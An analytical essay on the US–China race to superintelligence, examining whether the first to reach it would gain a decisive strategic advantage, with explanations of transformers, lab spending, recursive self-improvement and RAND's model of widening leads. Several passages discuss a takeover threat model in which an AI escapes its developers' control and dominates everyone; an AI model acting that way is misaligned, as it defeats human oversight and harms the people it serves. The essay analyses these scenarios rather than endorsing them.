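# The race to superintelligence: whether the first to arrive would dominate, and how the race shapes what AI labs build

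## Superintelligence, architecture and the labs in the race

A handful of AI companies, backed by the governments of the United States and China, are racing to build superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of the race's participants and supporters believe that whoever finishes first will hold a lasting lead. The companies currently build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text, computer code and actions.

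### AGI and superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote it in their survey of expert opinion, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In a contest for wealth and power, the domains of interest are the economically and strategically important ones, such as science, engineering, planning and persuasion. An AI that greatly exceeded people in all of these domains would still count as superintelligent if it wrote poor poetry.

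Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it as AI that outperforms humans across most such work, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans. People can therefore agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke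 openly of AGI's arrival. But *From AGI to ASI* reports a fairly broad consensus that today's methods will not reach human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

Superintelligence is far more capable than AGI. To illustrate the gap, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Yet the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI is software. A company with one AGI could run millions of copies, speed them up and let them share what each has learned. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a workforce would fall short of superintelligence, even if each copy were only at human level. This is why people often use "the race to AGI" and "the race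 to superintelligence" to mean the same thing.

### How a language model works

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A transformer predicts the next piece of a text.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer begins with attention, an operation that moves information between tokens. In "the river had flooded the bank", attention lets the vector for "bank" take in something from "river", which shifts it towards the meaning of a shore and away from that of a lender. To do this, the layer computes three new vectors for every token: a query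 *q* (what the token is looking for), a key *k* (what it offers) and a value *v* (the information it passes on). The share of attention that the current token gives to token *j* is

share of *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The shares add up to one, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the result goes up to the next layer. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the whole procedure starts again for the next token.

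Two features of this design come up again and again in arguments about what might replace it. Since every token looks back at all the earlier ones, the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long costs four times as much. And the number of layers is fixed, which means that a standard transformer spends about as much computation on a comma as on the crucial step of a proof. It can work longer on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. (Recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before each token, is an attempt to get around that.)

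The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model stores a great deal of information but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

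Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards good attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. For conversation, the reward reflects human preferences, while for mathematics and programming a computer can check the answer or run the code. The stages after general pretraining used to be a minor part of training, but according to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year they have started to match and even overtake pretraining in their use of compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models.

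The last ingredient is reasoning at run time. Before answering, the model writes out a chain of thought, breaking the problem into steps, trying approaches and dropping the bad ones. Each token in the chain requires another pass through the model's layers, so the model gets better answers by using more compute at run time. Developers also build AI agents by connecting models to web browsers, code editors and other tools and letting them pursue a goal over many steps.

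### Architecture, training method and scale

A new model can beat its predecessor because of a new architecture, a new training method or greater scale. Readers can rarely tell which from headlines about a "breakthrough". The difference matters in a race because a rival may be able to copy an idea within weeks but would need longer to build a data center.

Architecture is the design of the network itself, meaning which computations it performs on its input and in what order. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, uses attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published designs. The other 48 use DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. Most architectural changes have been smaller.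 In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with models from 2024 and 2025 and remarks on how similar their structure still is. That comparison relies on published designs, though, and the leading American labs disclose little about theirs.

A training method is the procedure that sets the weights. Reasoning models are the obvious example of a change in training method. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that a project in mid-2023 first convinced the company that it could scale up the training of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. This required no new kind of network. Different training gave a transformer weights that made it much better at mathematics and code.

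Scaling means improving models mainly by using more compute, data and parameters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, as computing per dollar rose 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware rose 2.5 times. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to about a third of the previous year's level. Together, these factors give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, which the team rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", or a thousandfold in three years. On a logarithmic scale, a bit less than half of that growth comes from better algorithms and the rest from spending and better chips. Each factor is uncertain, and other estimates put the contribution of algorithms at twice as much.

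Most of these ideas were small improvements that accumulated, rather than inventions on the scale of the transformer. Some exist to reduce the computation that scaling requires. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only a fraction of its network on any one token. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, from November 2026, has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion at a time. Pachocki treats new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because the researchers who make meaningful algorithmic progress tend to have access to a lot of compute. His company long ago organized its research around a few very scalable directions, so his view may partly describe that choice. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute gains to searching more cleverly, and point out that adding compute to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess.

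A paradigm is the wider recipe of architecture, training method and source of improvement that a field builds on. The current one is to pretrain a large transformer on human text, refine it with reinforcement learning, let it reason at run time and keep making everything bigger. Longer memory or learning after deployment would extend that recipe. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more dramatic departures, such as a move to brain-like chips, and consider those nearly impossible to forecast. A new architecture can fit within the existing paradigm, as Qwen's mixed design does.

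### The competitors and their spending

Few companies are frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability available. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as of late 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their best models are closed, so customers can use Claude, GPT or Gemini over the internet, but the weights stay under the company's control. The lead changes often, so any ranking is soon out of date. At the start of December, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model while still doing most of his own work with one of Anthropic's. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also train models.

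Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and trail the closed frontier by some months. There are many more of these companies than there are at the closed frontier. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers the number of companies a national strength, since the failure of one or two would not take China out of the race.

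The US and Chinese governments do not obviously want the same thing from AI, so the United States may to some extent be racing toward a goal that China is not pursuing. Rendall and colleagues cite two signs that a race narrative has taken hold in Washington: a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways because of Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry. Gul describes a greater Chinese interest in practical applications and in spreading AI through the economy.

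The money is easier to pin down than the motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected the capital spending that five large US technology companies expect for 2026:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
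| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion |

That adds up to as much as $828 billion, not far short of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defense in a year, though it covers all capital spending, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they have rented much of their computing power from larger companies. Microsoft and Amazon have also invested billions in them. The spending is heavy even for firms this rich. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

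### Recursive self-improvement

Labs are spending so much so early partly because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, stronger AI. A better model speeds up research, which yields a still better model. Progress accelerates if each round adds enough, but levels off if ideas get harder to find or if experiments and chip factories limit the pace. The early rounds are under way. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production software, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving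 AI*. But people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once, Fortune (2026) reported. No AI can yet design its successor without human help, and Anthropic does not regard this as inevitable.

Whether the race makes sense depends on three questions. Would the first to build superintelligence dominate everyone else, with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, or only have a head start? If it would dominate, is racing rational, given that a rival might win and no lab yet knows how to reliably control such a system? Would a new architecture change who is ahead?

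## The claim that the first to superintelligence will dominate

The claim is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a lead so large and lasting that nobody else can overturn it. This is much stronger than saying that early builders will make a lot of money or that a country is better off ahead than behind, which few people dispute. People who repeat the claim often don't say how early the winner has to be or whom it would dominate, partly because several writers put the claim together over sixty years while working on different questions.

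### From Good to Bessent

The oldest part of the claim is the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one. The better machine could then do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

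Good's argument compares machines with people. It does not imply that the first lab to build such a machine would stay ahead of the second, because the explosion could happen inside one lab or across many at once. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who later tried to formalize Good's idea, treats whether the explosion would be local or distributed as a separate problem.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the idea of a contest between builders. It asked whether the frontrunner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". This is a very high bar. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also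 be much harder than destruction, since a country that can devastate its rivals has not dominated them if they can still retaliate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned this into a claim about states in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then be worth at least 20 or 30 years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner's example of such a gap is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent military could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival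 could fire them. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot-run factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

By the same arithmetic, a two-month lead amounts to a bit under two years, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of months could plausibly be decisive, because in a fast enough explosion a few months separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far beyond it. The case for a short lead being decisive therefore depends almost entirely on how steep the explosion is. Aschenbrenner also doesn't take an American lead for granted. He warns that security at the labs is so weak that China could steal their algorithms or the finished weights.

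American officials have since adopted the claim. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). By June he was calling China getting ahead the biggest AI risk America faced (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he ruled out a pause because China would not pause, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Curi and colleagues). Two weeks later President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*).

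Bessent's version is the vaguest because it specifies neither a level of capability nor the size of the lead. In April he had put America's lead at only three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. If any lead were enough, the United States would already dominate China. Bessent presumably means a larger lead, or a lead with much more capable AI, but those are different predictions. The government's later diplomacy does not show which he means. A dialogue with Beijing that he described in November covers model testing and serious incidents but contains no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

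Statements like these are good evidence of what the contestants believe, but not of what the winner would get. A race is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets nearly all the value, but contestants will also run it that way if they merely think so. In a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers the case where they are wrong. The United States and China could race for an advantage that superintelligence does not confer, and end up in something like the nuclear standoff, with more dangerous weapons on both sides and neither able to win. The amount spent on AI therefore proves little about what the winner would gain. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Graylin attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to the belief in a decisive advantage, and observes that its loudest proponents are labs and investors with a commercial interest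 in lighter regulation and more government funding. That interest is a reason to examine their arguments closely, though it does not make them false.

### A company, a state or the AI itself

The winner could be a company that dominates its market, a state that dominates other states, or an AI system that dominates everyone, including its builders. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph.

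For a company, winning the AI race means gaining customers and profits. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes between winning by owning the openly available models that everyone else builds on and winning by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy already puts China ahead in open models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But a popular model does not give its maker the power to command anyone. Graylin argues against a decisive advantage partly by citing usage data from the code editor Cursor, where the top model changed nearly every month in 2025. This is fair evidence against any one company locking in its customers, but it has little bearing on states, because a country can stay ahead for years while its own companies keep swapping places.

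A company that pulled far ahead would still be subject to a government. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this problem in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace (2014) hosted. One estimate there was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase, to the equivalent of a trillion dollars, would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought that before the firm got that far, governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. The figures are less reassuring now, because a company that invests $200 billion a year needs only a fiftyfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. But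 the point about governments does not depend on those figures and still holds.

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison is at least relevant to whether the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate, because a state already has an army. It does not show what a lab could do. The Manhattan Project's scientists built the atomic bomb, but this did not give them control of the United States. Participants in the 2014 discussion argued over whether the United States could have conquered the world in 1945 with its first few bombs. Grace found this plausible, but noted that it would have been hard for any small group inside the project to do so.

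Bostrom was mainly concerned about the AI system itself. He warned that the fate of humanity would depend on the machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This could happen even if reaching superintelligence first would not let a country such as the United States or China dominate the others. Mateusz points out that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization without giving any country a reliable way to dominate the rest.

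Historical restraint does not show that an AI would hold back, either. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. But Bostrom argued that much of what holds humans back might not hold back an AI, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything hurts more than doubling helps. The average result of that bet is exactly what they started with (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1), so an AI that cared only about the average would be indifferent at even odds and would take the bet at a 51% chance of winning.

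### The argument in five premises

The state version is the one that officials invoke, and it takes five premises to reach the conclusion that the first to build superintelligence will dominate:

1. Superintelligence is reachable, and people can say roughly when someone will reach it.
2. The first to reach it has a lead that lasts or grows.
3. The lead converts into economic or military power that rivals cannot resist.
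4. The winner controls the system.
5. The winner uses its power to stop the others.

All five premises have to be true, which makes the conclusion less likely than any one of them. If each premise has an 80% probability, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But a person can find every premise convincing and still think the conclusion is probably false. Even so, a one-in-three chance that a rival will rule the world would frighten any government.

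People who doubt the argument usually doubt only one or two of its premises. Chinese theft of American algorithms, which worries Aschenbrenner, would make the premise of a lasting lead false. The premise about control was there from the start, in Good's condition that the machine be docile. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz adds that people who are nominally in charge but cannot exercise their authority in practice have already lost control.

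The third premise contains two different routes to power, economic and military. Mowshowitz reasons that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of its economic strength, much as labor is today, and that this could happen without anyone gaining full strategic dominance. Military dominance would need something more dramatic, such as cyber weapons or drone swarms that could defeat a nuclear power.

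People discuss the last premise least, perhaps because the behavior it describes sounds villainous. Yet Aschenbrenner recommends that democracies use their lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, much as American power backed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that used its superintelligence only to cure diseases and raise incomes would leave its rivals free to build their own.

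The company and AI versions of the claim depend on different premises. To dominate a market, a company needs a lead that lasts long enough to lock in customers, but it does not need power that armies cannot resist. For the AI itself to dominate, the premise that its developer can control it must be false. The developer's lead does not have to last either, as long as the AI escapes human control before anyone can contain it. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore makes domination by a state less likely and domination by an AI more likely.

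None of the five premises implies that anyone ought to race. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that a decisive advantage is possible from three others: that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is the best option even after China reacts. Someone could accept that the first to superintelligence would dominate and still oppose a race, for instance because they expect both sides to cut corners on safety.

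### One week early and two years early

A lab that builds superintelligence a week before its closest rival is first, and so is a lab that builds it two years before anyone else, but only the lab with the two-year lead is far ahead. Neither lead by itself makes a lab dominant, because dominance depends on whether the others can resist.

Even a week's lead has some value. In June 2026, Congressman Brian Mast argued that even six days matter, in a news article on the website of Senator Banks's office (2026). He said a country with a model that is good at finding holes in software could use those days to fix its own software before a rival had the same model. That advantage would be temporary. At Aschenbrenner's pace of ten years' progress in one, a week amounts to about ten weeks of ordinary research, which is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to design, build and deploy a new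 kind of air force. A two-year lead amounts to at least 20 years of ordinary research, close to the gap in the Gulf War.

A lab with a two-year lead also has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines that developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems are safe. If its rival did not stop, a lab that began the pause two years ahead would end it a year and a half ahead, while a lab that began it a week ahead would end it nearly six months behind.

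Even so, a two-year lead might not bring dominance. Thieves could copy the weights in the third month. The government could take over the system, leaving the lab without the power to dominate, or the lab could use the two years only to sell subscriptions. A lab with a one-week lead could in principle dominate if a few days were enough to go from a slight edge to being able to disable every rival. The main question here is how fast the system improves. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

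### The objection that there is no finish line

All this assumes that someone will reach superintelligence at a definite moment. Graylin denies this, arguing that AI development is continuous along many dimensions and that no single threshold confers omnipotence. The technology analyst Dan Wang also sees no clear end point and no medal for first place, in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence. He would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations and getting companies to use the technology well.

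The objection seriously weakens the first premise, at least the part about dates. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records such forecasts. A failed forecast does not show that such a machine is impossible, but even after one is built, people may not agree on the date. The Council on Foreign Relations asks how anyone will know when AGI has arrived, and with so many definitions in use there may be no single answer. In September Trump made agreement harder by announcing that US government documents would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, as Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, and Innocent reported. If the term covers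 every chatbot, it no longer identifies a milestone that anyone could be the first to reach.

But the claim can hold without a finish line, just as one side can lose a war that has none. It needs a point at which the leader can stop the others and they can no longer stop the leader. Reaching that point depends on how far ahead the leader is, not on which benchmark it has passed or whether anyone calls the result AGI. Bostrom's definition fits this version of the claim, since it mentions domination and no particular level of intelligence. Wang's doubt is also compatible with it, because Wang makes an exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately.

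Both sides appeal to the atomic bomb. Graylin and Wang point out that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered greatly in the Second World War, which would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, argues that even a short monopoly creates a strong incentive to use it before it ends. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason, and Alexander thinks a superintelligence might offer a more tempting option, such as a bloodless change of regime.

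Von Neumann's plan might not have worked. As one participant in Grace's discussion noted, the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and it might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. There are therefore two possible explanations for why the United States did not dominate the world during its four-year nuclear monopoly. It may have been able to but chosen not to, which would count against the premise that winners use their power. Or it may never have had enough bombs, in which case it failed to turn its lead into power. Either way, being first with the most powerful weapon in history was not enough for world domination.

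The objection therefore defeats the popular version of the claim, in which some lab announces AGI and the contest is over. It does not defeat the version in which the leader gets so far ahead that the others cannot respond. If rivals stay a few months behind and progress is gradual, as Wang expects, the leader may never get that far ahead. That outcome becomes much more likely if self-improving AI extends the leader's advantage faster than rivals can copy its advances.

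## When a lead grows and when it fades

A lead in AI is a gap in both time and ability. The gap in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the gap in ability is how many times more capable the leader is now. Labs and officials nearly always talk in months, but whether rivals can resist the leader depends on the gap in ability, which can be very small or very large for the same three-month lead.

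### From months to ability

Suppose that two labs follow the same path, one a few months behind the other, and that capability doubles every *d* months. A lead of *L* months then makes the leader more capable by a factor of

ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

A three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, if the doubling time is six months, and by a factor of 2³, or 8, if it is one month.

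The usual unit for measuring a doubling in capability is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A system with eight times the effective compute is better, but nobody can say that it is eight times as clever. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the whole industry gains a factor of eight in about 11 months. A three-month, eightfold lead during very fast progress would therefore be worth nearly a year of progress at today's pace. That is a serious advantage, but much less than the 20-year gap in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison.

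Suppose the leader automates its research today and starts doubling every month, while the follower, three months behind, still doubles every six months. Over the next three months, the leader improves eightfold and the follower 1.4-fold, which only brings the follower to where the leader was when it began to speed up. The ratio between them has grown from 1.4 to 8. If the follower now automates its own research and speeds up just as much, the ratio stays at 8 and the lead stays at three months.

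A speed-up that eventually reaches both labs widens the gap only once. The gap keeps growing only if something stops the follower from getting the same speed-up or if progress keeps getting faster. With a doubling time of two weeks, for example, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 64 or more.

### How much automated research could speed up progress

Eth and Davidson (2025) studied what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research, from choosing the questions to training the next system, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Sytsma (2026) uses their estimates in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling effective compute about every six months. Full automation could plausibly make progress three to six times faster, cutting the doubling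 time to one or two months.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose every doubling of software quality also doubles the rate at which the automated workforce does research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long, so a doubling in six months is followed by one in 4.5 months and then one in 3.4. If each doubling requires three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of AI research so far that the feedback could overcome these diminishing returns. But researchers also had far more computing power each year over that period, so it is uncertain how well the record applies to a workforce that grows while its supply of chips does not.

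Eth and Davidson examine two other bottlenecks, training time and experiments. Training a system from scratch takes months, and even a million brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for the run to finish. A lab whose training runs take three months can't double its capability every month unless it finds ways to improve a model without starting over. Many experiments also need a lot of compute, and the researchers would compete for the same chips. Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both bottlenecks. For example, better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could get progressively shorter. The workarounds make a runaway feedback loop possible but don't establish that it is likely.

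Because compute is a bottleneck, a lab that automates its research first but has few chips could speed up less than a lab that automates later but has many.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

A lead might become decisive without an intelligence explosion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument Sytsma cites, argued this in 2019. He imagined AI transforming the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to take over the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that size are common in technology. A company or country that began the period with such a lead and kept it for a few years could therefore gain a decisive advantage even if progress was continuous throughout.

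Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the part about keeping the lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, the leader is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 secrets put the leader less than four months ahead. A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader's stock of secrets grows in the same proportion.

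Whether a lead grows or fades depends on where the ideas come from. If each lab relies only on its own discoveries, the lead in time holds steady, like the three seconds between two identical cars accelerating onto a highway one after the other. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and the lead shrinks dramatically in time even as it grows slightly in ideas. Kokotajlo still thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

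The correction is less damaging if power depends on how many secret ideas a leader has rather than how many months those ideas are worth. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his rough model did not settle this. He had assumed that power depends on a lead in time, and that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. Even so, his correction rightly focuses on how much of the leader's progress its rivals also get.

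### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma modeled this disagreement mathematically. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it until the follower can no longer catch up soon enough to matter strategically. This definition concerns wealth and leaves open whether the richer side could force the other to do anything.

The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them. Δ*x* is the gap in technology (how good each side's AI is), Δ*z* is the gap in deployment (how widely each side uses AI in its economy), and Δ*h* is the gap in the hardware available to run AI. Together they produce Δ*y*, the gap in income per person. All four are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

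The gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δ*x* = φ + λx·Δ*x* + β·min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

change in Δ*z* = ξ + ρ·Δ*x* + λz·Δ*z* − τ·max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

change in Δ*h* = ψ + μ·Δ*y* + λh·Δ*h*

Each λ is a single number, and λx is the one for technology. A negative λ makes a gap close by itself. For example, a λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years. The "min" in the technology equation means the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The "max" in the deployment equation is zero while hardware is plentiful and holds deployment back once hardware runs short.

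| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: it closes if λx is negative and feeds on itself if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | Low end: how fast research goes out of date. High end: Eth and Davidson |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centers |
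| β | How much deployment improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ | How much of an income advantage goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current spending to wartime mobilization |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

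After the head start wears off, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and feedback alone determines whether the gaps shrink or grow. If λx is positive, they always grow, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The gaps can grow even when λx is negative and technology steadily leaks to the follower.

With plentiful hardware, this happens if

βρ > λx·λz

The technology gap grows if what the leader learns from deployment, β·Δ*z*, is greater than what it loses as rivals copy the technology, |λx|·Δ*x*, so the deployment gap must be more than |λx|/β times the technology gap. The deployment gap grows only while it is less than ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. Both gaps can therefore grow together only if |λx|/β is less than ρ/|λz|, which rearranges to the condition βρ > |λx|·|λz|. Good AI attracts users and users make the AI better, but the lead grows only if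 this loop runs faster than rivals copy the technology and catch up in using it.

With scarce hardware, extra demand for AI does not help the leader, since it has no chips to meet it. The loop has to go through money. Better AI raises income, income buys hardware, and hardware lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. When investment responds quickly, the income gap is Δ*y* = Δ*x* + Δ*h*, and the same reasoning gives the condition

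βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't prevent it. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader down, but it also keeps a poorer follower from catching up if the leader puts enough of its income into new capacity.

Sytsma gives several sets of parameters to illustrate different views of AI. In the "stable gap" set, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and λx(λh + μ) is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. The first product is smaller, so the gaps close. In the "development flywheel" set, all three λ values are −0.2, so rivals catch up faster, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. This makes βμ 0.09, which is larger than λx(λh + μ) at 0.02, so the gaps widen. The table also includes the "scaling wall" set, in which the λ values are −0.25 and the feedback is weak (β is 0.05,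 ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01).

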